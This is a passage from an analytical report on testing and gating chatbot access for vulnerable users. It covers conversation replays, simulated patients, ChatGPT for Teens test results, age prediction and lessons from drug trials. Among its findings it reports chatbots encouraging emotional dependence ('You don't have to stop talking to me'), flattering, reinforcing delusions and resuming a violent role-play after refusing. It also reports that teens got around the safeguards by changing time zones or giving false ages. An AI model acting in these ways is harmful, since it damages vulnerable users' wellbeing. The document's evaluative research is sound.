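In all three cases, assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate. Chance may explain the two smaller errors, since a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 is only about six cases in 200,000 conversations. The self-harm forecast also looks better when compared with a replay of the previous model, which gave a rate of 6.2, because the comparison correctly indicated a fall. But the forecast for dependence was too low by a factor of three, too large an error to be chance. A company that relied on it would have expected this behaviour to fall slightly, when it actually rose to two and a half times its previous rate.

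Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the live product, which engineers can fix. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can't follow a user who returns each evening because of what the model said the night before. Preliminary tests with several replies didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts, but a few more replies are still very different from weeks of attachment. Replaying conversations would probably have worked well for a fault that appears in single replies, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

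This method can miss problems in small groups because overall rates can hide them. By OpenAI's figure, 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share of conversations came from these users, a replay of 200,000 conversations would include 140 of theirs. If the new model reinforced delusions in 10% of those 140 instead of 5%, the count would rise from 7 to 14, and a few grading mistakes could hide the change.

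Unexpected kinds of behaviour are even harder to find. With about 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues could only rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. A fault that affected only this 0.07% could appear in 4% of their conversations and still go unnoticed.

The replays also left out conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family might well choose a Temporary Chat.

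OpenAI could replay more conversations from the groups it is worried about, such as those its systems have flagged for signs of distress. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures. Replaying conversations would work for teenagers who already use ChatGPT, but a company that had successfully kept teenagers out would have none of their conversations to replay.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

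### Simulated patients

When no suitable conversations exist, an AI model can play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with 30 simulated users. Each user had one of five conditions, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six goals, such as getting permission to do something risky. The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with simulated psychosis and mania, and least concerning with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

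The behaviour also got worse as conversations went on, which a test with single questions would miss. Part of this decline may be an artefact. A conversation ended as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed badly, so the worst reply would often be the last. The simulated users were also trying to make the chatbots fail, so the scores don't show how often chatbots fail with real patients.

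Clinicians rated 44% of the exchanges with simulated users as genuine-sounding and another 36% as broadly plausible. The AI judge's scores agreed with individual clinicians' ratings (r = 0.49) slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (r = 0.41). This makes the judge about as reliable as one more clinician, but the clinicians often disagreed.

Simulated users can sound real but behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and rarely objected when the chatbot made a mistake. This made the chatbots look more successful than they were with real people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with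 each other scored 93. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

The same faults could matter more when a simulated user asks for help with depression than when one books a flight. A real patient may mention suicidal thoughts only after an hour, or deny them when asked. A simulated patient who reveals everything in the first message gives the chatbot a much easier test.

Simulators also imitate some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. If something similar holds for teenagers or people with dementia, simulations would be least reliable for the groups a company most needs to test.

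Researchers already use stand-ins for young people. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) tested their chatbot with artificial users and clinical experts. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) used trained adults to play young people. The advocacy group Common Sense Media has also had testers pose as teenagers. Human actors can hesitate or change the subject more naturally than artificial users, but tests with them are slower and harder to repeat for every new version of a chatbot.

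Testing a model with simulated users before real ones is useful mainly because it can show that the model isn't ready. If a chatbot encourages a simulated manic user to stop sleeping, its developer doesn't need to test it on a real patient to know it has a fault. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, and would justify a small supervised trial rather than a general release to vulnerable people.

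### Effects over months

Researchers have to follow real users to find out how months of use affect people. A simulated user has no friends to lose touch with. A developer could instruct one to become more isolated after 100 conversations, but the result would only reflect the instruction.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept relying on a chatbot for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the users had chosen how much to rely on it, and almost two-thirds didn't answer the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can fully account for them if the people doing worst dropped out for reasons the first survey didn't record.

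Researchers could get better evidence without giving anyone a chatbot they expect to be more harmful. They could recruit heavy users of companion chatbots and give a random half of them a version designed to be safer, such as one that encourages them to see their friends. After six months, they could compare the two groups' loneliness and contact with other people. The trial could include some people who were excluded from the existing trials, provided that clinicians monitored both groups and had a rule for stopping early if the new version proved worse.

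## Opening chatbots to children and teenagers

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and added most of its protections for teenagers from September 2025, when millions of teenagers were already using it. Its terms require users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI doesn't check for that permission at sign-up.

Parental controls came first, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* describes how they work. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts an invitation from the other. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI also promised to alert parents when its systems detected acute distress. Parents get a notice if their teenager unlinks the accounts.

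These controls only help families who set them up. In January 2026 OpenAI therefore began using age prediction to apply some protections automatically, and on 18 August it combined these measures with new ones in ChatGPT for Teens. This is the same app and model with different settings, instructions and filters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it switches on for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The main features are:

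- a study mode that guides students with hints instead of answers, and "Study Hours" when new chats start in that mode;
- reminders to take a break, which NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports should appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours;
- alerts to linked parents about eating disorders, in addition to the existing ones about suicide, self-harm and violence;
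- rules against using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that ChatGPT has feelings.

OpenAI's main argument for admitting teenagers is that they learn from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping them out until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That category is too broad to tell us much, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT about photosynthesis may also talk to it about wanting to die the same week. OpenAI's head of youth and families also argued, in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, that teenagers without a safe version would go to less safe models.

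OpenAI announced the next, stricter restriction on 30 October. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change would roll out over the following weeks. Most of the earlier protections were meant to keep teenagers from being harmed, but this one is mainly about misuse, since OpenAI presented it as a way to prevent violence. ChatGPT will also refuse a 16-year-old who wants the information for a crime novel, because OpenAI seems to have decided that it can't reliably distinguish such requests from those of someone planning an attack.

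### Google and children under 13

Google opened its chatbot in an order closer to staged access. Adults got the chatbot, then called Bard, in March 2023, and teenagers in most countries got it that November. In May 2025 Google began opening it, now renamed Gemini, to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Google notified the parents, who could turn the chatbot off.

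Google doesn't have to guess the ages of these children, because a parent set up the account. But a child who borrows an adult's account still gets the adult version. Admitting people in order of age is a gate only if the company requires some evidence before each step. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rates both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk", the same rating it gave ChatGPT in October 2025. In August 2026 Google turned Gemini on in Google Classroom for schools, so more children will get access through their teachers.

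### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and its current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describe most of the process:

1. The system collects signals about the account, such as how long it has existed, when the user is active, what they generally talk about, and what age they gave.
2. A model uses these signals to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI told Axios that this can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protections in the meantime.
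3. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches to teen mode. OpenAI wrote in January that it would also default to a safer experience when it was unsure.
4. An adult in teen mode can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and doesn't pass them on to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI stops estimating the age of anyone who has verified it. For everyone else, the estimate can change as new signals come in.

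The system can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that it had classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate it would class about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI has since strengthened the system, and the current rate may be lower.

There seems to be no public figure for how often ChatGPT's age detection mistakes adults for teenagers, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom considered the age check an invasion of privacy. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to complain, so OpenAI will hear much more about wrongly restricted adults than about missed teenagers. If it responds mainly to complaints, it will tend to make the system too lenient.

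Suppose the system misses 12% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults, a figure made up for this example. If a share s of N users are minors, the system wrongly restricts 0.05 × (1 − s) × N adults and correctly restricts 0.88 × s × N minors. For a million users, that gives:

| Share of users who are minors | Adults wrongly restricted | Minors correctly restricted | Minors missed | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
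| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 49,000 | 17,600 | 2,400 | 74% |
| 10% | 45,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 | 34% |
| 30% | 35,000 | 264,000 | 36,000 | 12% |

As the share of minors among users rises, the number of wrongly restricted adults falls slowly, but the proportion of restricted users who are adults falls quickly. A homework app could therefore receive far fewer complaints per restricted user than a tax-advice app using the same system.

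If 10% of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users were minors, the system would wrongly restrict 45 million adults. Many teenagers give their real age, however, so the system only has to find the others. If half of the 100 million minors were honest, the other 50 million would be among 950 million accounts registered as adults. At the same error rates, the system would flag 44 million minors and 45 million adults, so just over half of the people it flagged would be adults.

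### A test before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the new mode, and it repeated the tests afterwards. It published the results on 7 October 2026 in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from 13 July to 17 August and half from 25 August to 28 September. Both rounds used the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, mainly a 13-year-old's linked to a parent and a 17-year-old's that was unlinked.

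The mental health part had 390 different prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional, or a general medical resource. The table gives the share of answers to those 201 prompts on the 13-year-old's account.

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
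| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. ChatGPT had missed almost as many before the launch. The share of warranted referrals made fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance.

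The overall figures also combine large changes in opposite directions. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. It rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and other substances.

Answers were about half as long after the launch, which may explain some of this. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking follow-up questions, such as whether the user felt faint. The share of answers to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from almost all to 13%. On the full set of mental health prompts, the reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth, because the shorter answers used more clinical vocabulary. They were probably not easier for a 13-year-old to read, even if that was the reason for shortening them.

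The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, identified fainting after purging as dangerous, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm, and it refused explicit sexual and romantic role-play before and after the launch.

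More referrals wouldn't always be better, so a fair test also has to count unnecessary ones. The clinicians thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A chatbot that added a hotline to every answer would score 100% on the 201 prompts, but teenagers would soon learn to ignore the hotline.

The new rules did little to change how ChatGPT handled emotional attachment. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on both accounts, and most answers were nearly the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned that sleep is important. In one violent role-play, it said it would not continue, then did so in the next sentence.

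Several of the advertised features were easy to get around or rarely worked:

- With study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch, although it usually suggested study mode first.
- A teenager could leave study mode during Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from the message.
- A teenager could escape the hours when ChatGPT was unavailable by changing the time zone on their device.
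- Only two break reminders appeared in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats.

Fried (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that OpenAI confirmed the way out of Study Hours was intentional. The company had consulted teenagers and education experts and wanted a flexible tool rather than a lock. That is a reasonable choice for homework, but it doesn't explain why the break reminders didn't appear as promised.

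In a small failure that recalls the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation with a supposed teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices to ask which of two answers the user preferred. If OpenAI trains on such votes, it may be learning from people when their preferences are least reliable.

### The dispute over alerts and age

In a separate test of parental alerts, the institute linked each of more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders from the first few messages, and no parent account received an alert.

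Alerts did arrive in the longer tests, which lasted weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. Two more came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited for the accounts to finish linking, which takes about three hours. It added this waiting period to its help pages only after seeing the draft. When the institute checked, some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, said several accounts past the waiting period still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

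The institute didn't publish how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were six, each with the same independent chance of triggering an alert, seeing no alerts would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 40%. That is weak evidence about the exact rate, but a parent would find even 40% alarmingly low. If the system caught 95% of such conversations, two valid accounts would both fail to trigger an alert only once in 400 tries.

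The explanation based on account history is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for weeks, so the linking delay could explain some of the difference. They also had many more chances to trigger an alert. OpenAI may also have good reasons to wait for more than one message. If 100 million young users had linked accounts and OpenAI falsely flagged one in 1,000 of them each week, 100,000 families a week would get a frightening false alert.

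The testers also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. ChatGPT never switched to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it repeated that age back to them. OpenAI replied that the switch deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test can't show that the accounts would never have switched.

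But if OpenAI is right about the timing, a 13-year-old who lies about their age can still use a version with weaker protections for two weeks. Requiring several signals also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer experience when unsure, because a user who registers as 19 and then claims to be 13 gives it good reason to be unsure. OpenAI could switch such accounts to the safer experience immediately and let adults appeal, though this would restrict some adults who were joking or writing fiction.

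OpenAI also said that, in its own larger dataset, hotline displays to users under 18 increased during the period. This could be true even if the institute's figures are right. Displays increase if more teenagers discuss suicide, or if ChatGPT shows hotlines more often to people who don't need them. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious disclosures that led to a hotline display, before and after the launch.

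### How far the results can be trusted

The biggest problem with the before-and-after comparison is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of such a change from that of teen mode. Running the same 390 prompts on an adult account in both periods would have partly solved this. If hotlines had also disappeared from the adult answers about depression, the cause would probably have been a new model. The effect on teenagers is the same either way, but what OpenAI would need to fix depends on the cause.

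The testers were adults in the San Francisco area following prepared scripts. Real teenagers may be vaguer, use different slang, or mention a crisis only after months of homework questions. These differences could make ChatGPT look better or worse than it is. Explicit disclosures should be fairly easy to detect, so unrealistic acting probably doesn't explain the missing alerts. The results for emotional attachment are less reliable, because a scripted question about ChatGPT's favourite colour doesn't show how it treats someone who has talked to it every night for months.

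The institute also didn't measure how closely its reviewers agreed with each other, and it didn't test voice conversations.

No one measured the health of actual teenagers, so we don't know whether naming fewer hotlines harmed any of them. Few people call a hotline because a chatbot mentions one, and encouraging teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult might help more of them than the hotlines did. But it might not help a girl whose father abuses her, like one of the characters in the alerts test.

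ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Funding from OpenAI would normally raise concern that the rating was too lenient, but ChatGPT received the worst one available, "Unacceptable Risk". Money from OpenAI's competitors could bias the rating against ChatGPT. Common Sense Media also campaigns for limits on children's use of AI, which may be a stronger source of bias than the funding. Because the methods and counts are detailed, readers who disagree with the rating can still use the results.

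The institute recommends keeping teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safety features work. Its results don't really show that this would make teenagers safer, because it compared two versions of ChatGPT rather than teenagers who use it and teenagers who don't. The results support the narrower demand that OpenAI fix the alerts and crisis answers and stop advertising them as reliable.

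### What a gate would have required

Some independent evidence about ChatGPT and teenagers existed before August 2026. Working with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions in young people, although they had improved at handling explicit suicidal statements. This was a reason to test the next version of ChatGPT specifically on depression and psychosis.

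In its launch post, OpenAI described the features and said it had begun adding tests for under-18s to its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. These tests cover how models answer difficult questions about subjects such as self-harm. On launch day, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked for figures on how well OpenAI detects false ages, how long alerts take, how often they fail, and how many families have linked their accounts. The launch post included none of these figures. In the post, OpenAI also announced the eating disorder alerts, which did not start working until 10 September, more than three weeks later.

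A gate would have required OpenAI to set thresholds for these things and meet them before the launch. OpenAI could have run the same crisis prompts through the old and new versions and required that answers about suicide, psychosis or depression not get worse. For alerts, it could have set a minimum share of serious test conversations for which an alert had to reach a parent within an hour, and a maximum rate of false alarms. For age prediction, it could have published both error rates and how long a switch usually took.

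OpenAI may have run some of these tests privately. It also introduced the new features to teenage accounts gradually, so for several weeks it had a natural comparison group. It could have checked whether teenagers who got the new version early opened crisis resources more or less often than those still waiting, and stopped the rollout if the results looked bad.

If the new version had failed, teenagers could have kept using the July one. OpenAI could also have split the package, launching the study tools in August and holding back the shorter crisis answers until they included hotlines as often as the old ones did.

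## The costs of admitting vulnerable groups last

Admitting vulnerable people last protects them only if they don't use the product before their turn and would have gained little from it in the meantime, and neither condition reliably holds in medicine.

The US FDA can require companies to study many new drugs in children, and companies usually finish these studies after the drugs are on sale for adults. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* looked at 117 drugs whose studies were due by the end of 2024. By then, only 64 of the labels (55%) had gained information about children, after an average of 5.6 years. That average leaves out the other 53 drugs, so the typical wait is longer.

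For 57 of the 64 drugs, the new label extended approval to children, or to more children. The other seven new labels added that the drug had not proved safe and effective in children. Caution was right for those seven, but their labels took the longest to change, an average of 8.3 years, and doctors may have been giving the drugs to children all that time.

Other counts are similar. *Mini-Tablets*, a 2022 review, put the gap between a drug's approval for adults and the availability of information on its use in children at about 7 to 10 years in many cases. *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* found a gap of up to 7.5 years for new injected or infused antibacterial drugs between 2000 and 2020, and the gap didn't shrink. It attributes the delay to the difficulty of enrolling children, a shortage of experienced trial networks, and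 testing requirements that it considers excessive for relatively safe drugs. *Paediatric Medicines in Europe* found that EU approvals of new active ingredients for children rose from 10.6 a year to 14.6 after a 2007 reform. But their share of all new active ingredients fell from 45% to 29%, so children fell further behind adults.

When evidence is lacking, doctors often prescribe off-label, meaning for an age group or a use that the regulator hasn't approved. Most babies in intensive care get at least one drug this way. If a child's infection resists every older antibiotic, the doctor has to estimate a dose of the new one or withhold it. A child in a trial would take the same drug, but researchers would choose the dose carefully, watch for harm and record what happened. Keeping children out of trials can therefore leave them just as exposed, without anyone recording the results. In one extreme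 case, children took codeine for generations before anyone reviewed the deaths.

### Pregnant women and the first COVID-19 vaccines

The companies that developed the first COVID-19 vaccines left pregnant women out of their Phase 3 trials. Many got vaccinated anyway, and by the end of February 2021, more than 35,000 vaccinated Americans had told v-safe, a government monitoring programme, that they were pregnant. Pfizer began a separate trial in pregnant women that month and planned to enrol about 4,000 but recruited fewer than 400. Once health authorities recommended the vaccine in pregnancy, few women wanted to risk getting a placebo.

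Other women waited to be vaccinated. In Brazil, only 40.3% of pregnant women and new mothers were fully vaccinated by 29 March 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines Confer Protection in Hospitalized Pregnant and Postpartum Women*. Reasons for waiting included fear for the fetus and a wish for more information about safety in pregnancy, which earlier trials could have supplied. Exclusion from trials explains only some of the low uptake, because some women also distrusted how quickly companies had developed the vaccines, and religion, money and education played a part.

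Waiting for the vaccine was dangerous. Among Brazilian women in hospital with severe COVID-19, those with two doses had 80% lower odds of dying than those with none. The vaccinated women may have differed in other ways, but the comparison also leaves out women the vaccine kept out of hospital. In the Italian region of Lombardy, none of the 53 pregnant women admitted to intensive care in 2021 had been vaccinated (*SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Uptake during Pregnancy in Regione Lombardia, Italy*). Few pregnant women had been vaccinated early that year, however, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

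*Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Understanding SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection During Pregnancy* cites an estimate that there might have been considerably fewer stillbirths and deaths of mothers in the pandemic if trials had included pregnant women and vaccination had then spread equitably among them. The estimate assumes both changes, and including pregnant women in trials would not have guaranteed equitable uptake.

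Corticosteroids, which reduce deaths from severe COVID-19, show a limit to this argument. RECOVERY, the British trial that established their benefit, admitted pregnant women. Yet doctors still gave these drugs to pregnant patients less often than to others, according to *Call for a unified approach to Monkeypox infection in pregnancy*. Formally admitting a group doesn't help much if few of its members take part or if doctors remain nervous about treating them.

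*Clinical trials and pregnancy*, by Zavala, Karron and Faden, describes a consensus among national and international groups that pregnant women need protection "through research", not from it. This principle is about who takes part in studies, and it doesn't imply that everyone should get a new product on the first day.

### How many children already use chatbots

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12. The US has roughly 37 million children aged 9 to 17, so about 25 million have used one.

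The next table covers children who use any kind of AI, including the summaries in search results, and gives the share who have ever used it for each purpose.

| Purpose | Age 9–12 | Age 13–15 | Age 16–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fun or entertainment | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Making images, stories, music or apps | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice about their health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |

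In addition, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with AI, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems.

Companion apps are much less widely used than general assistants. In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. A ban on companions for minors would therefore affect a small minority, while a ban on all chatbots would take away a tool that most children have used.

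The fact that they use chatbots doesn't show that access is good for them. In the American survey, 17% of those who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Of that 17%, 53% hadn't told a trusted adult, so a company can't rely on parents' complaints to find out what goes wrong.

### Who might lose most from waiting

Some of the children a cautious company would admit last seem to rely on AI the most. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who have trouble focusing on school assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. Among AI users who feel lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never feel lonely. AI may be helping these children or may be a poor substitute for the help they need. Daily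 users were also more likely to feel lonely than children who rarely or never used AI (54% against 33%), but the survey can't show whether AI use led to loneliness or loneliness led to AI use.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to come from teenagers. Some users turned to an AI companion when their parents were unavailable or when they couldn't get an appointment with a professional. One tried out different pronouns and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit, and another practised telling a crush how they felt. But others gave up sleep and schoolwork, and one had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The posts can't show whether benefits or harms are more common, because the researchers searched for signs of overreliance.

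In one clear case, disabled people got access first rather than last. In March 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, began testing a tool that describes photographs. It used image abilities that ChatGPT's ordinary users didn't get until that autumn. Nearly 200 blind or partially sighted people tried it at first, and about 16,000 were using it by September. These users were more vulnerable than most in one respect, since they couldn't easily notice when the model misread a medicine label. But they also had the most to gain, and they could find faults that sighted testers would have missed. Early access might make sense for people who can't speak or who struggle to read for the same reasons, though the example is weaker support for opening a companion app to someone with psychosis.

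People who can't get care are a harder case. The therapy chatbot trials found that symptoms of depression improved more with a chatbot than without one. Critics reasonably object that the trials didn't compare chatbots with good treatment, but for someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist, the relevant comparison is with no chatbot. However, the trials left out many of the people in most danger.

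### What happened when Character.AI closed its chats

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company limited these chats to two hours a day, with the limit falling over the following weeks. The company also planned a system for checking ages and an under-18 version for making videos, stories and streams with characters.

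The restriction probably kept out some teenagers, but enforcement was weak at first. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, alleged that children could still reach the open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, also describes signing up with a false age as easy.

There seem to be no public data on where the excluded users went, but the available totals suggest that many never left. Before the restriction, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, of whom around 10%, or about 2 million, were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Almost a year later, it had roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to company legal filings cited in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt.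 What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). But the children may be using the features that stayed open to them, and the earlier figure probably didn't include many who had lied about their age.

Whether excluding teenagers from a chatbot reduces total harm depends heavily on where they go. Suppose that a share s of them move to another chatbot that is k times as risky for them, and that the rest come to no harm. Total harm then falls only if s × k is less than 1. If 40% move to a chatbot that is three times as risky, s × k is 1.2, so harm rises by 20%. If only 10% move there, harm falls by 70%. The calculation should also include teenagers who stay by posing as adults, because they lose any protections meant for their age. Nobody seems to have measured s or k for Character.AI.

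The nearest comparison is Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. Bloomberg Government's *Alternative Social Media Apps Surge as Australia Teen Ban Starts* (2025) reported that on the ban's first day, the three most-downloaded free apps in Apple's Australian store were alternatives the ban didn't cover. Some people therefore looked for substitutes quickly, but the rankings don't show how many were under 16 or kept using the apps. One of the three, Coverstar, markets itself as a safer app for children, so the substitutes aren't always worse than the banned apps.

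Teenagers also lose harmless uses. In *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026), researchers argue that the ban stopped creative and playful experiments as well as dangerous conversations. One user in the Reddit study had relied on a companion app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues found that such users could support stronger protection but object to abrupt, total restrictions.

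A company can make closing a service less painful for its users. China's rules on companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Around that time, several large providers restricted or retired the companions that users had created. The notice they gave and the arrangements they made for saving conversations varied widely. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied how users responded on the social network RedNote. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them, but found that saved conversations didn't necessarily restore the shared memories or the familiar manner. The study doesn't separate minors from adults, and minors may be less able to rebuild their companions.

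Character.AI's adult users may soon face the same loss. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

### Targeted safeguards or a closed door

Ambrose (2026) argues against bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help to fund. She accepts that child suicides and other recent events show that regulation is needed. But she thinks legislators are copying methods used for social media that cut children off from the benefits without targeting the risks. Age checks for everyone also inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information.

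Ambrose's main alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a phone or computer as a child's once, and the device would then signal this to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content for the user. She also favours better parental controls, rules for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, and more funding for research.

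The flag would avoid many of the errors of age prediction and collect much less data than an identity check. But it is optional, so it helps least where parents are absent or uninterested. In the American survey, 41% of children who use AI said no parent had talked to them about using it safely. Blocking restricted content also does little for a teenager who grows dependent on conversations that contain none of it. Ambrose advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o update, where flattery was the main fault.

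Those who favour restriction reply that targeted safeguards often don't work. After its launch, ChatGPT for Teens scored below the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines. The institute worries that parents will trust protections that frequently fail. Parents who trust them may watch their children less closely than parents who know there are no protections.

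Companies also tend to act late. eSafety found that none of the four companion services it questioned in October 2025 had meaningful age checks. Afterwards, Character.AI introduced checks in Australia, Chub AI left the country, Chai put its chats behind a subscription, and Nomi promised more age checks. This is decent evidence that a regulator's attention can lead companies to add safeguards they had not introduced by themselves.

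OpenAI cites the risk that teenagers will go elsewhere as a reason to keep them on ChatGPT. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, instead argues for checks on every chatbot, since users will otherwise move to the least restricted one. Her argument works only if the rules reach small and foreign services, and evidence from the UK isn't encouraging. According to Fortune (2026), a survey of 1,270 British children and their parents found that respondents widely saw the age checks under the UK's Online Safety Act as weak and easy to get around.

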